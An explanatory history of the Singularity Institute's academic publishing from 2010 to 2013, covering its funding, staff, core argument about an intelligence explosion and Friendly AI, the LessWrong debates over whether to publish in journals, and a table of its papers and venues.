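# The Singularity Institute's academic papers and book chapters, 2010–2013

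## What was the Singularity Institute?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small Californian non-profit concerned with what would happen if people built machines more intelligent than themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, founded it in 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its mission, according to its *Strategic Plan* (2011), was to "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". In February 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its older web pages now carry the later name. This is why *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), a Singularity Institute appeal for donations from December 2010, appears under MIRI's name.

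At the time of that appeal the institute had four resident researchers, up from three a year earlier. It also hosted visiting fellows, from undergraduates to PhDs, who stayed for two or three months at a time. The best account of who did what comes from notes that Holden Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took while interviewing staff in February 2011. Michael Vassar, the president, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of the literature on everyday questions such as diet. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into two books on rationality. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas published in academia, wherever they might fit.

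So two people did most of the academic work, and one of them was not yet on the payroll as a researcher. The institute hired Shulman only at the end of summer 2011, after a long stretch of volunteer work that included several papers, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, recorded that December when he had just taken the job. Pay was modest. Karnofsky's notes list $36,000 a year for Salamon, $60,000 for Vassar and $80,000 for Yudkowsky, while most of the visiting fellows received only room and board.

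The institute took in $914,898 in 2010 and spent $644,669, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Donations made up 83% of the income. The staff had given Karnofsky lower figures, but those were rough spoken estimates, so the filing is more reliable. They also told him that $250,000 of the past year's money came from the investor Peter Thiel. If all of it fell within 2010, that is about a third of the year's donations. The institute had depended on a few rich supporters before. *SIAI* (2011), a study of the tax filings by a LessWrong member with no tie to the institute, found that three donors, including Thiel, had given $323,000 in 2007, most of that year's public support. The same study found that $118,803 was stolen in 2009, a large sum for an organisation of this size.

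The rest of the 2010 income came from programmes, which in practice meant the Singularity Summit. The institute started this annual conference at Stanford in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Admission was free until 2008. By 2010 the Summit drew over 600 people and 22 speakers to San Francisco and made a small profit. Its speakers over the years included Peter Norvig, Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers. They gave the institute some prestige, but Karnofsky told the staff that few of the impressive speakers explicitly endorsed its mission.

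LessWrong, a discussion site for essays on rationality, launched in 2009. Yudkowsky's long series of posts, the Sequences, formed its core, and by August 2011 the institute claimed over 100,000 unique visitors a month. The institute found many of its donors and recruits there, and its people used the site to try out ideas and argue about strategy in public. LessWrong was formally a joint project with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford University and the institute's closest academic partner. Bostrom wrote papers with both Yudkowsky and Shulman, which was valuable to an institute with no university affiliation.

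### The argument it wanted heard

The institute's case begins with human-level AI, meaning machines roughly as capable as a person across the whole range of mental work. The most important kind of mental work in this argument is designing AI. In his letter at the front of the strategic plan, Vassar put the turning point at the moment when machines surpass people at it. Those machines could then design better machines, which could design better ones still, and intelligence might rise quickly from around the human level to far beyond it. The mathematician I. J. Good named this process an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

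In the institute's papers, "singularity" usually means the same thing. Kurzweil and others used the word for accelerating technological change in general, and this overlap was unhelpful to the institute. Muehlhauser himself thought the subject rather silly when he knew only a little of Kurzweil's work, but changed his mind after encountering the arguments of Good, Yudkowsky and Chalmers.

The worry about an intelligence explosion is what would follow it, not the explosion itself. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had recently become a donor, said in the December 2010 appeal that humans became the dominant species by being the most intelligent one, and that this century they would "cede that crown to machines". If machines get that far ahead, the future depends on their goals. In his letter, Vassar promised unprecedented well-being if those goals were stable and beneficial. The institute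 called AI of that sort Friendly AI. Even without malice, a machine would be dangerous if it pursued some unrelated goal with great competence and had no particular regard for people.

A machine that rewrites its own code could also change the code that determines its goals, deliberately or by accident, so giving the first version good goals would not ensure that later versions kept them. In February 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that one of their main theoretical questions was how to design a system that keeps the same goals as it repeatedly rewrites itself. The institute, like Tallinn, thought humanity would have only one chance at the transition, so the problem had to be solved before such machines were built.

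Few of these ideas began with the institute. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list earlier discussions going back to Alan Turing in 1950, including those by Good and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularised the term "singularity". The institute stood out because it treated these ideas as practical work. Its strategic plan called it the only organisation dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI.

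Readers could reject the institute's argument at several steps. One may doubt that human-level AI will arrive soon enough to be worth planning for. Another may accept that but doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow, perhaps because each improvement in intelligence could be harder to find than the last. A third may accept both and still see no need for Friendly AI, believing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself how to behave well. The institute had to persuade all of these people, and they worked in different academic fields.

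### How academic publishing sorts work

Someone who looked into the institute in 2010 was unlikely to start with a journal. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post, was written by someone who knew the issue only from LessWrong, a related blog called Overcoming Bias, and conversations with Vassar. An academic would find this a strange way to learn about a research programme. Academics have more to read than they can manage, so they filter texts by place of publication, which indicates who has already checked a text and how thoroughly.

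Blog posts have the lowest scholarly standing. Nobody checks them before they appear, although commenters can criticise them severely. A working paper or technical report looks more like scholarship, with an abstract and a list of references, but the author's own organisation issues it, so no outsider can block its publication. Much of what the institute counted as its research was of this kind, including Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

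A preprint can look identical to a working paper, but its author has submitted it to a journal or book, or plans to, and has put a copy online in the meantime. Its standing depends on what the editors decide.

Conference papers are harder to classify because fields treat them differently. In computer science, referees read the full paper, the organisers publish it in a volume of proceedings, and it can count for as much as a journal article. In philosophy, a conference often accepts a talk based on an abstract, and the paper may never be published. Institute researchers and fellows presented four papers at two conferences on computing and philosophy in 2009, including Shulman's "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions". Muehlhauser left all four out when he later listed the institute's peer-reviewed work in the LessWrong post *Three new papers on AI risk*. He included two papers from the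 proceedings of a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, the attempt to build AI with broad, human-like abilities.

The next type of publication is the chapter in an edited volume. Editors plan a book, invite authors or call for submissions, and usually have outside experts or the other contributors review the drafts. The review can be thorough, but an editor who has invited a chapter wants it in the book, and outright rejection is less common than at a journal. Academic volumes are also expensive, and few people buy them.

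The journal article is the standard form of publication in philosophy and most of the sciences. The editor sends the manuscript to referees, who are generally anonymous and have no stake in its publication. They may reject it outright or after asking for changes. Muehlhauser put the delay at four months to two years. Publication gives the author a place in the citation indexes, a permanent archive and a forum where critics can publish replies. Journals differ enormously in standing, so how much publication means depends on the journal.

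### What had passed review before 2010

Muehlhauser counted three peer-reviewed publications from the institute before 2010, all of them book chapters by Yudkowsky.

"Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a theory of how a general intelligence might be built up from simpler layers, appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. The other two were in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited and Oxford University Press published in 2008. "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks" applies the psychology of judgment to disasters and has little to do with AI. "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" makes the institute's central case and matters most of the three for what came later. Yudkowsky had written both chapters in 2005, about three years before they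 were published.

The label "peer reviewed" comes from Muehlhauser, who applied it to these chapters in a post meant to show how fast the institute's output was growing. The editors also had ties to the institute. Bostrom ran its closest partner, and by 2009 Goertzel was its director of research. That doesn't make the reviewing a sham, but a sceptic could fairly ask how a journal editor who had never heard of Yudkowsky would have judged the chapters.

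The institute did not always distinguish between grades of publication when it presented itself. Its strategic plan names six "foundational publications", but only one, the 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, is also on Muehlhauser's peer-reviewed list. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an author biography in the online magazine Cato Unbound, lists *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and then the two Oxford chapters, without indicating that *Creating Friendly AI* had met a lower standard for publication. A philosopher on a hiring committee would notice the difference, but a general reader would not.

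In March 2011, Muehlhauser wrote on LessWrong that after ten years the institute had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals. This is consistent with his later list, because the institute had produced reviewed chapters, unreviewed reports and a number of conference talks, but no papers in the kind of journal where most philosophers and cognitive scientists would look.

Muehlhauser more or less admitted that he was an odd person to give this advice. He had never published in a philosophy journal. He wrote a blog called Common Sense Atheism, had recently quit a job in IT, and had since been reading through the literature on machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines act ethically. He had been living in Los Angeles and assumed he wasn't special enough to apply even for an unpaid fellowship, until Louie Helm, then an institute volunteer, talked him into it over Skype.

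He moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in April 2011 as a visiting fellow. One of his first projects was the strategic plan, which took him over a hundred hours. It listed publishing more research among its top priorities, partly for the institute's credibility. The institute hired him as a researcher at the end of the summer, at the same time as Shulman. By 10 December, when he posted the video, he was executive director, about nine months after first making contact. Vassar kept the title of president but gave up his salary to start a company in personalised medicine.

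## Why did it want to publish in academic venues?

Muehlhauser's remark about the missing journal articles came from a longer piece, *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (2011). SIAI was the usual abbreviation for the institute. He estimated that he had read about 80% of the machine ethics literature, and he thought that on the most important issues the field hadn't quite caught up with where Yudkowsky was in 2001. He softened this criticism in a footnote, placing part of the blame on the institute because it had put its ideas online but had never presented them in the language, style or journals that academics expected.

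He conceded that the institute's researchers could work faster when they didn't have to read hundreds of mostly useless papers and then do the hard work of writing their own. He still thought publishing in journals might be worth the effort, and gave five reasons.

He wrote first that many donors could tell a conference paper from an article in a mainstream journal, and would value the institute more if it published the latter. He thought publishing would also make the institute look less like a cult. It would save time that people at the institute and on LessWrong spent on what he called dumb questions, such as why nobody simply programs the AI to maximise human happiness. Anyone who asked this in 2011 had to read dozens of interdependent blog posts with their own vocabulary. A short article with references could answer the question once.

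His other two reasons were about the research. Able outsiders might make progress on Friendly AI if they read about it in a form they trusted. He gave the example of Gert-Jan Lokhorst, a philosopher interested in machine ethics, who might never have heard of Yudkowsky or might not have had time for work that hadn't passed peer review. Publication would also invite criticism, some of it correct.

These reasons differ more than Muehlhauser acknowledged. A respectable article can impress donors who never read it, but only people who read it can offer help or criticism. He also named no donor who had asked for journal articles, and his claim about Lokhorst was a guess.

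Some readers took the advice as an ultimatum. Muehlhauser added a note saying that he was making recommendations, not demands, and that he was already writing a journal paper on Friendly AI. In another note, he explained that he had written "philosophy journals" but meant cognitive science journals, because he considered the two subjects practically the same.

### The recipe, and a worked example

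According to Muehlhauser, the easiest way to get published is to be a respected academic at a major university, and the next easiest is to find a co-author who is one. He said everyone else has to learn the style of English-language philosophy by reading hundreds of articles. He advised them to place the paper in the existing literature, explain which questions it tackles and why anyone needs another answer to them, and send a good third draft to the philosophers whose work it discusses. He thought these philosophers would probably read it, because philosophers get much less attention than scientists do. He recommended that beginners submit to less prestigious journals first, then to *Minds and Machines* or *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, and perhaps, after a couple of successes, to one of the major general philosophy journals, though he advised against high hopes.

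Most of this is what a doctoral supervisor would say. His worked example, in which he imagined writing *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) with Yudkowsky for a journal in 2004, is more interesting.

Yudkowsky had introduced his central term with an example in which one of two boxes contains a diamond. You guess that the diamond is in box A, but it is in box B. You are going to choose A, but in a sense you want B, and Yudkowsky called what you want in this sense your "volition". Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers already had words for it. In their terms, you desire the diamond as an end, and you desire box A only as a means, because you falsely believe it contains the diamond. If you knew the truth, you would take box B. The literature on informed desire, meaning what a person would want if fully informed, is large and precise, and a journal would expect the authors to choose a version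 of the concept and cite the people who use it.

"Extrapolation" caused more trouble, because Yudkowsky used it in two senses. In the box example, your beliefs change and your ends stay the same. But he also wanted to extrapolate to what people would wish if they "had grown up farther together", and a person who grows up differently may stop caring about diamonds, which is a change in ends. Muehlhauser mentioned one way this might happen, in which the brain's reward signals gradually lead a person to want a means for its own sake. A miser who once wanted money for what it could buy would be an example.

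The two operations need different justifications. The box case has a fairly clear test, which is to tell the person where the diamond is and see which box she takes. Changed ends have no such simple test, because the result depends on which changes she goes through, and she may not want what her later self would want. An argument that an AI should act on people's informed desires therefore does not show that it should act on the desires they would have after becoming different people. Muehlhauser thought that blending the two without justification would definitely keep the paper out of mainstream journals.

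His proposed changes come to this:

| Yudkowsky's term in 2004 | What a philosopher would write |
|---|---|
| Volition | Informed desire: what a person would want if fully informed |
| Extrapolation, in the box example | Choosing better means to the same ends, given true beliefs |
| Extrapolation, by growing up together | A change in what the person desires as an end |
| Spread | Uncertainty |
| Muddle | Inconsistency or incoherence |

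The last two rows only change the labels, but the rows on extrapolation do more than that, as the comments under Muehlhauser's post show. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, ran a quick search on the academic terms and found that some of his objections to Yudkowsky's CEV proposal were standard objections to a known family of theories, which define what is good for people by their idealised preferences. He asked what Yudkowsky had added to these theories. Muehlhauser replied that he had not meant to claim that CEV solved their outstanding problems. He said it was more ambitious than any other theory of the kind he had seen, and probably more problematic for that reason. He admitted that he had tried to read the CEV paper a few times but had become so confused, partly by its double use of "extrapolation", that he never fully understood it.

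This is better evidence for his case than anything in the five reasons. He couldn't get through the paper even though he had quit his job to work on these questions, and an academic with no prior interest would surely have given up sooner.

According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful but left it out because the paper did not go far enough into implementation for it to matter. Another commenter doubted that it mattered much for a proposal as ambitious as CEV. Yudkowsky's defence is reasonable for a sketch, but readers still have to work out which of two theories the paper describes.

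### Yudkowsky on the audience

Yudkowsky was unimpressed by the general plan. He asked the other commenters, roughly, whether they agreed that after publishing a paper in a philosophy journal so that academics could discuss it without losing face, you would have to write a separate essay for anyone who wanted to understand the ideas, including philosophers.

Several people disagreed. One was baffled, since Yudkowsky himself often cited academic philosophers such as Chalmers, Bostrom and Derek Parfit. Yudkowsky turned out to have a particular paper in mind, by David Sobel, which Muehlhauser had linked to as a major work on fully informed desires. Yudkowsky had opened it hoping for details about how to define an extrapolated volition, and gave up after a couple of pages. Muehlhauser agreed that he would never write a paper that way. Yudkowsky accepted that Bostrom writes clearly and that CEV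 needed rewriting.

His more serious objection was about the audience. "Philosophers are not the actual audience," he wrote; the actual audience was the general public and competent researchers in artificial general intelligence. He thought a philosopher with something to contribute to Friendly AI could rewrite it in plain English. He would reject out of hand any ethical theory that did not assume analytic naturalism, roughly the view that moral claims can be analysed into claims about the natural world, because nobody could turn such a theory into a computer program. He accepted that there was some case for reaching the real audience indirectly, through philosophy journals, as long as nobody mistook that method for the goal.

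This is a strong position given what the institute believed. If the outcome depends on whoever builds the first human-level AI, a philosopher's opinion of the institute matters only if it eventually affects the builders or helps someone solve the problem. Yudkowsky also worried that Friendly AI would become a subject in which people earned prestige by writing papers that were hard to read.

Muehlhauser accepted Yudkowsky's choice of audience but argued that journals were the way to reach it. The AGI researchers Yudkowsky cared about read *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*, he said, and these journals expected the style he was recommending. People working on decision theory or the logic of obligation published across many philosophy journals, so the institute would have to publish there to reach them. Yudkowsky also couldn't keep other people out of the subject. They were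 already writing about it as "machine ethics", with some proposing Kantian machines, and Muehlhauser thought clear papers might stand out among their work.

He gave no evidence for his claim about what AGI researchers read. He had a list of the journals where people published on these topics, but that was not evidence of what the people most likely to build such a machine read. If there were only a few dozen of them, the institute could have written to each one. Yudkowsky's two audiences, on the other hand, left out the donors, who paid for all of this and whom Muehlhauser had put first.

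One commenter wondered why the institute wasn't already publishing, given how hard it was trying to be taken seriously. Yudkowsky answered that only he and Carl Shulman at the institute could write such papers. He was busy with his book, and he thought Shulman was writing papers, but perhaps not with this subject as his highest priority. A professor might be able to supervise a postdoctoral researcher on the visiting fellows programme, but that would not be easy to arrange.

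Muehlhauser had also noticed that nobody at the institute seemed to have philosophy as their primary training. When commenters suggested sharing the work among volunteers, he thought those with university access could help by downloading papers. For his own project he had collected everything he could find under about ten keywords, skimmed it all and then read the papers that mattered. He was sceptical about sharing out the writing, because almost nobody is trained to think and write like a mainstream philosopher. Another reader proposed Muehlhauser himself ("I vote for Luke"). That summer Yudkowsky appealed on LessWrong for donations to employ Muehlhauser full time, saying the institute "desperately needs someone who is not me" to write material based on cognitive science.

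### Second thoughts in April

Before that, Muehlhauser changed his mind. On 10 April 2011 he posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, which briefly gave four reasons. Articles that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had put on websites seemed to have attracted more attention, and done more good, than their journal articles. Writing for journals took a lot of time, money and expertise. It also meant dealing with biased reviewers and journals' aversion to novelty. It was easier to collaborate with established academics and greatly influence them, as Shulman was doing. Muehlhauser still liked the standard academic format because it was readable, but he had moved "hugely" towards not publishing in journals. When asked whether he would argue for this at the same length as his earlier advice, he said probably not.

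The replies were mostly better than the post. Shulman's, for example, gave evidence for Muehlhauser's new position even though Shulman rejected it. He had just read a dissertation from Rutgers, then ranked second in the world for philosophy, on how to act when you are uncertain about what is right. Its author named three inspirations in the introduction, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, and discussed Yudkowsky the most. So an unreviewed report from 2001 had reached a philosopher at a leading department without being published in a journal. Muehlhauser had used Shulman as an example for the other side, so Shulman added that he did favour publishing in mainstream venues.

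One dissertation is little evidence of how often this happened. Another commenter found on Google Scholar that Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* had already overtaken his online introduction to Bayesian reasoning in citations, although the chapters were much more recent. That supports academic publication, at least if the institute wanted citations. But the comparison isn't clean, because the chapters covered different topics from the introduction and were free online as well as in the book.

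The same difficulty affects Muehlhauser's point about websites. If academics read the preprints Bostrom posted partly because they expected a good journal to publish them, some of the credit belongs to the journal. A mathematician in the thread said that people in his field were somewhat more likely to look at a preprint once a major journal had accepted it, and Muehlhauser agreed.

Commenters also pointed out that a good article takes a long time to write wherever it appears, and that Muehlhauser had not estimated the extra work needed to satisfy a journal. His suggestion about established academics had another problem, which was that it might not build the institute's reputation. Shulman had so far appeared mostly in the acknowledgements of other people's papers. His involvement may have influenced the authors, but it did little for the institute's name. Muehlhauser conceded that if Shulman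 became a co-author, the institute would in a sense be publishing in journals after all. Someone proposed leaving journal publication to the FHI.

Other commenters defended peer review as worthwhile in itself, whereas the first debate had treated it mainly as a requirement for gaining a reputation. One of them argued that referees' detailed criticism usually turns a pretty good paper into a really good one. Another argument was that review keeps authors honest. An author who posts a paper on a website can misdescribe rival theories or review the earlier literature selectively, and readers from outside the specialism won't notice. On this view, those readers are justified in giving more weight to a paper that has passed review.

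The thread then turned to Grigori Perelman, who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Written-up versions of the proof did later go through review, and the rules of the million-dollar prize for it required publication, so his case does not clearly show that important work needs no journal. One commenter asked whether anybody would have noticed the proof if Perelman had been "some guy" with no reputation as a mathematician. Someone answered that he might have had to write to a few mathematicians, as Srinivasa Ramanujan did when he sent his theorems to three academics at Cambridge, one of whom recognised their brilliance. Mathematicians can check a proof whoever wrote it, but the institute's papers were mostly philosophical arguments about machines that did not exist. Readers could not check those arguments in the same way, so the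 author's standing was bound to count for more.

Despite the April doubts, the strategic plan made publishing a priority, and Muehlhauser went on to write papers himself. In June 2012, by then executive director, he said he no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts.

### The argument of June 2012

He said so in reply to Alyssa Vance, who had argued on LessWrong that academic papers were a terrible discussion forum. The institute had published many papers on Friendly AI in the preceding months. Vance objected to using papers to exchange, criticise and build on ideas, but said she was not arguing against publishing them. She was glad that someone was writing the ideas up, and thought prestige and grants might be good reasons to publish.

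She had eleven objections, several of them about speed and access. A blogger can post an essay, get comments within hours and write a follow-up the next day, while a paper takes months to write and more months to appear. When Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute on LessWrong that spring, Yudkowsky posted a long reply about three weeks later. Journals commonly charged $30 or more for a single article, and a serious project needs dozens or hundreds. Many academic books had print runs of a few hundred copies, fewer than the average LessWrong post had views.

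Vance also objected that academia selects for conformity, while the institute's ideas were far from conformist. She wrote that reviewers accepted few papers, let obvious errors through, and usually knew the author's name, which favoured people from prestigious universities. She also thought it significant that so little of the institute's own history was academic. Anna Salamon was the only director or staff member with an academic background, and she had dropped out of her PhD to work there. The main ideas about Friendly AI had come out of conversations and mailing lists, and Vance thought even science fiction had contributed more than papers had. In her work on personalised medicine, she often read papers to learn how a drug affected people with a disease. But most of the institute's papers were informal philosophy, and she couldn't recall a paper ever convincing her of an informal philosophical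 argument.

Muehlhauser agreed with the central claim but denied that it applied, because almost all discussion of Friendly AI already took place outside papers. The day before, he had talked for three hours with Yudkowsky, Salamon and the computer scientist Paul Christiano, and they had covered more than a 20-page paper could, because they shared so much background that nobody had written up. Nobody was waiting for papers before working on the theory. The institute avoided paywalls and most of the delay by putting its papers on its own website, usually as soon as they were written, and far more people read them there than in the journals.

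Vance added a note to her post accepting that conversation was the main forum, but pointed out its limits. Few people can take part, nobody can look up the record later, and a participant can't wait three hours before replying. To get around these problems, she favoured a wiki on AI risk, which Muehlhauser himself had proposed the month before.

Academics in the comments thought Vance had misunderstood what papers are for. One explained that researchers discuss drafts and preprints first, and that publication then fixes a version others can rely on. An experimental psychologist said that most of the discussion in her field took place at conferences and in reading groups. Some of Vance's supporting arguments also failed. People usually write the abstract last, so a paper that opens with its conclusion did not necessarily start from it. A book that a few hundred university libraries buy can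 have far more than a few hundred readers.

### What the papers were for

If the papers weren't for discussion, Vance asked, what were they for? And if most readers found them on the institute's website, why not just publish them there and skip the journals? Muehlhauser gave five purposes:

- to catch the interest of smart people whom cheaper methods did not reach, including busy ones who used peer review to decide what to read;
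- to save time, because the staff couldn't have a personal conversation with every interested person and blog posts were often too disorganised to take its place;
- to gain some prestige and credibility, which mattered to many of the people the institute cared about;
- to show that the institute was capable of serious research, which a few blog posts and some secret work by Yudkowsky did not show;
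- to force its writers to be clearer, and to connect what they wrote with the relevant scientific literature.

Two of his original five reasons, help from outsiders and valuable criticism, don't appear in this list in their old form. Donors aren't mentioned either, although the prestige was presumably partly for them. The remaining reasons are mostly about recruitment and reputation, with some about communication and self-discipline. Vance's complaints about delay, moderation and one-way argument hardly apply to these aims, because a paper can be a poor place to argue and still persuade a stranger that the institute is worth contacting.

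Vance pressed Muehlhauser on recruitment. She suspected that academics who cited the lack of peer review as their reason for ignoring the institute would find another reason once its work had passed peer review. She asked who had come to the institute through its papers. Muehlhauser said he was still gathering data and didn't yet have permission to share most of it, but he offered two names. He then compared the institute's position to that of people who write to famous scientists, who receive a few supposed unifications of quantum theory and relativity every month and can usefully filter them by whether the author bothered to pass peer review. The analogy is a good reason to think the filter exists, but it doesn't show that academics who read a paper would then do anything for the institute, which was what Vance doubted. Muehlhauser had also claimed that it was easier to get people to read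 papers than Yudkowsky's Sequences. Vance replied that the comparison was unfair because the Sequences were so much longer, and he dropped the point.

Muehlhauser was more convincing about reputation. Vance thought that academic prestige came mainly from elite universities, to which most of the institute's people did not belong. Muehlhauser said that he didn't care about average prestige in academia. He wanted particular people to think the institute credible enough to read and engage with, and he believed many of them would never check an author's university but would notice whether the author had cited related work. He asked her to imagine a busy academic who receives *Creating Friendly AI* from one person and "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", a new chapter he had written with Helm, from another. None of the authors had an elite affiliation, but the chapter looked much less like the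 work of a crank, and Muehlhauser was probably right that the academic would open that one.

A well-referenced essay on the institute's own website might have had the same effect, and Vance thought writing one would take fairly little effort. Muehlhauser replied that she underestimated the work. Yudkowsky found that kind of writing very difficult, and CEV contained no citations, although philosophers had discussed its subject for centuries. One commenter concluded that trying to publish would be excellent discipline for him. Another said that anyone who had written a blog post to journal standard might as well submit it.

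Submitting papers also took less work for the institute than for most academics. Vance had just heard from a graduate student about a paper that took hundreds of hours over a year to get into print. Muehlhauser replied that academics put up with this because their careers depend on particular journals, while the institute's researchers had no such careers to protect. If a journal wanted thirty hours of revisions that they didn't think improved the paper, they would submit it elsewhere. He had used the helpful comments on his own two chapters for the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses* and ignored the rest. This saved work, but it also made publication weaker evidence of quality, because scientists who use peer review as a filter assume that authors can't ignore objections they dislike and move on to an easier venue.

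Near the end of the exchange he remarked that, when listing his reasons for publishing papers, "I didn't even think to mention 'to produce original research'". He declined to add it, though he said it sometimes happened. This fits his account that the work was done in conversations, such as the three-hour one with Yudkowsky, Christiano and Salamon. But he also wanted to show that the institute could do serious research, and an outsider who judged it by its papers would mostly be reading syntheses of arguments it already had.

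## What did it publish, and how did a paper reach print?

In the spring of 2012 Muehlhauser expected the institute's academic output to grow quickly. *Three new papers on AI risk* counts five peer-reviewed publications by its research fellows and associates from 2000 to 2011: Yudkowsky's three book chapters and two papers from the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Eight more were due in 2012. MIRI (2012) told supporters this as the "fun fact of the day" in its March progress report.

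Only four of the eight items Muehlhauser had forecast for 2012 came out that year. Three of the others were chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Springer did not publish until April 2013, and the fourth was a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky for a Cambridge handbook. Muehlhauser later added a corrected list for 2012 to his post, blaming "the endless delays of the academic publishing world". The new list also had eight items, because four conference papers he had not forecast replaced the four missing chapters.

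The table combines his lists, with authors as he gave them. It adds Yudkowsky's own chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, which the lists omit.

| Author | Title | Venue | Type | Promised | Printed | Tie to the institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Levels of Organization in General Intelligence | *Artificial General Intelligence* | Edited volume | – | 2007 | Staff |
| Yudkowsky | Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks | *Global Catastrophic Risks* | Edited volume | – | 2008 | Staff |
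| Yudkowsky | Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk | *Global Catastrophic Risks* | Edited volume | – | 2008 | Staff |
| Yudkowsky | Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures | AGI conference, 2011 | Proceedings | – | 2011 | Staff |
| Dewey | Learning What to Value | AGI conference, 2011 | Proceedings | – | 2011 | Associate |
| Shulman and Bostrom | How Hard is Artificial Intelligence? | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Journal | 2012 | 2012 | Staff; outside (FHI) |
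| Yampolskiy and Fox | Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence | *Topoi* | Journal | 2012 | 2012 | Former visiting fellow; associate |
| Sotala | Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads and Digital Minds | *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* | Journal | 2012 | 2012 | Former visiting fellow, staff from late 2012 |
| Sotala | Coalescing Minds | *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* | Journal | 2012 | 2012 | As above |
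| Armstrong and Sotala | How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to | Beyond AI conference | Proceedings | Not forecast | 2012 | Outside (FHI); Sotala as above |
| Dewey | A Representation Theorem for Decisions About Causal Models | AGI conference, 2012 | Proceedings | Not forecast | 2012 | Associate |
| Hibbard | Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors | AGI conference, 2012 | Proceedings | Not forecast | 2012 | Associate |
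| Hibbard | Decision Support for Safe AI Design | AGI conference, 2012 | Proceedings | Not forecast | 2012 | Associate |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import | *Singularity Hypotheses* | Edited volume | 2012 | April 2013 | Staff |
| Muehlhauser and Helm | The Singularity and Machine Ethics | *Singularity Hypotheses* | Edited volume | 2012 | April 2013 | Staff |
| Yampolskiy and Fox | Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model | *Singularity Hypotheses* | Edited volume | 2012 | April 2013 | Former visiting fellow; associate |
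| Yudkowsky | Friendly Artificial Intelligence | *Singularity Hypotheses* | Edited volume | Not forecast | April 2013 | Staff |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky | The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* | Edited volume | 2012, then 2013 | 2014 | Outside (FHI); staff |
| Muehlhauser and Bostrom | Why We Need Friendly AI | *Think* | Journal | 2013 | March 2014 | Staff; outside (FHI) |

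Muehlhauser also listed a paper by Shulman on brain emulations among those "(supposedly) forthcoming in 2013". The table leaves it out.

Muehlhauser's claim about fellows and associates held up, since eight is more than five, but the figures for staff are weaker. In the spring he had thought that staff members might publish four papers in 2012, equal to their total for all earlier years. The corrected list does credit four to research fellows, but Kaj Sotala wrote or co-wrote three of them, and the institute hired him as a fellow only in late 2012. Without his papers, the staff's total for 2012 is one, by Shulman and Bostrom. In March the institute was still calling Sotala a past visiting fellow and paying him to write a booklet for LessWrong meetup organizers. Two of his three papers were already on the spring forecast, so he had written them before he joined. Muehlhauser disclosed the hiring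 date in brackets under the list.

Bostrom also matters more to this record than the count suggests. He co-authored both of the journal articles in the table by people who were on the staff when they wrote them. The institute seems to have followed Muehlhauser's advice about finding a respected co-author, so it's hard to say how its staff would have fared with journals by themselves.

### Which venues took the papers

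Eight of the nineteen publications are chapters in edited volumes, six are conference papers and five are journal articles. Two of the journal articles appeared in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* and one in *Think*, a Cambridge journal subtitled *Philosophy for Everyone*. Shulman and Bostrom's paper was part of a symposium on an article by David Chalmers. None of the nineteen appeared in a leading AI venue, such as the journal *Artificial Intelligence* or the large annual conferences AAAI, IJCAI and NIPS.

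Five of the six conference papers come from the AGI series, a specialist meeting for people already interested in human-level AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a well-known neural network researcher, co-edited its 2011 proceedings, so people in the field did handle these papers. The series was also a good way to reach the AGI researchers Yudkowsky wanted as readers. But most AI researchers at the time worked on narrower problems and had little reason to read the papers.

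The two journals that Muehlhauser recommended in 2011, *Minds and Machines* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, are also missing. *Minds and Machines* did accept "The Superintelligent Will", one of the three new papers his post was named for, but Bostrom wrote it alone and Muehlhauser didn't count it as the institute's.

In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute told supporters that it had published over 30 research papers, which could easily have given them a more generous impression of its output. Muehlhauser's two tallies, which include papers by Sotala and the associates, add up to 13 peer-reviewed papers by the end of that year. By his standard, more than half of the 30 had not passed review.

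### The Springer volume

The book *Singularity Hypotheses* contains four of the nineteen publications, including the two that Muehlhauser co-wrote as the institute's main statements of its case.

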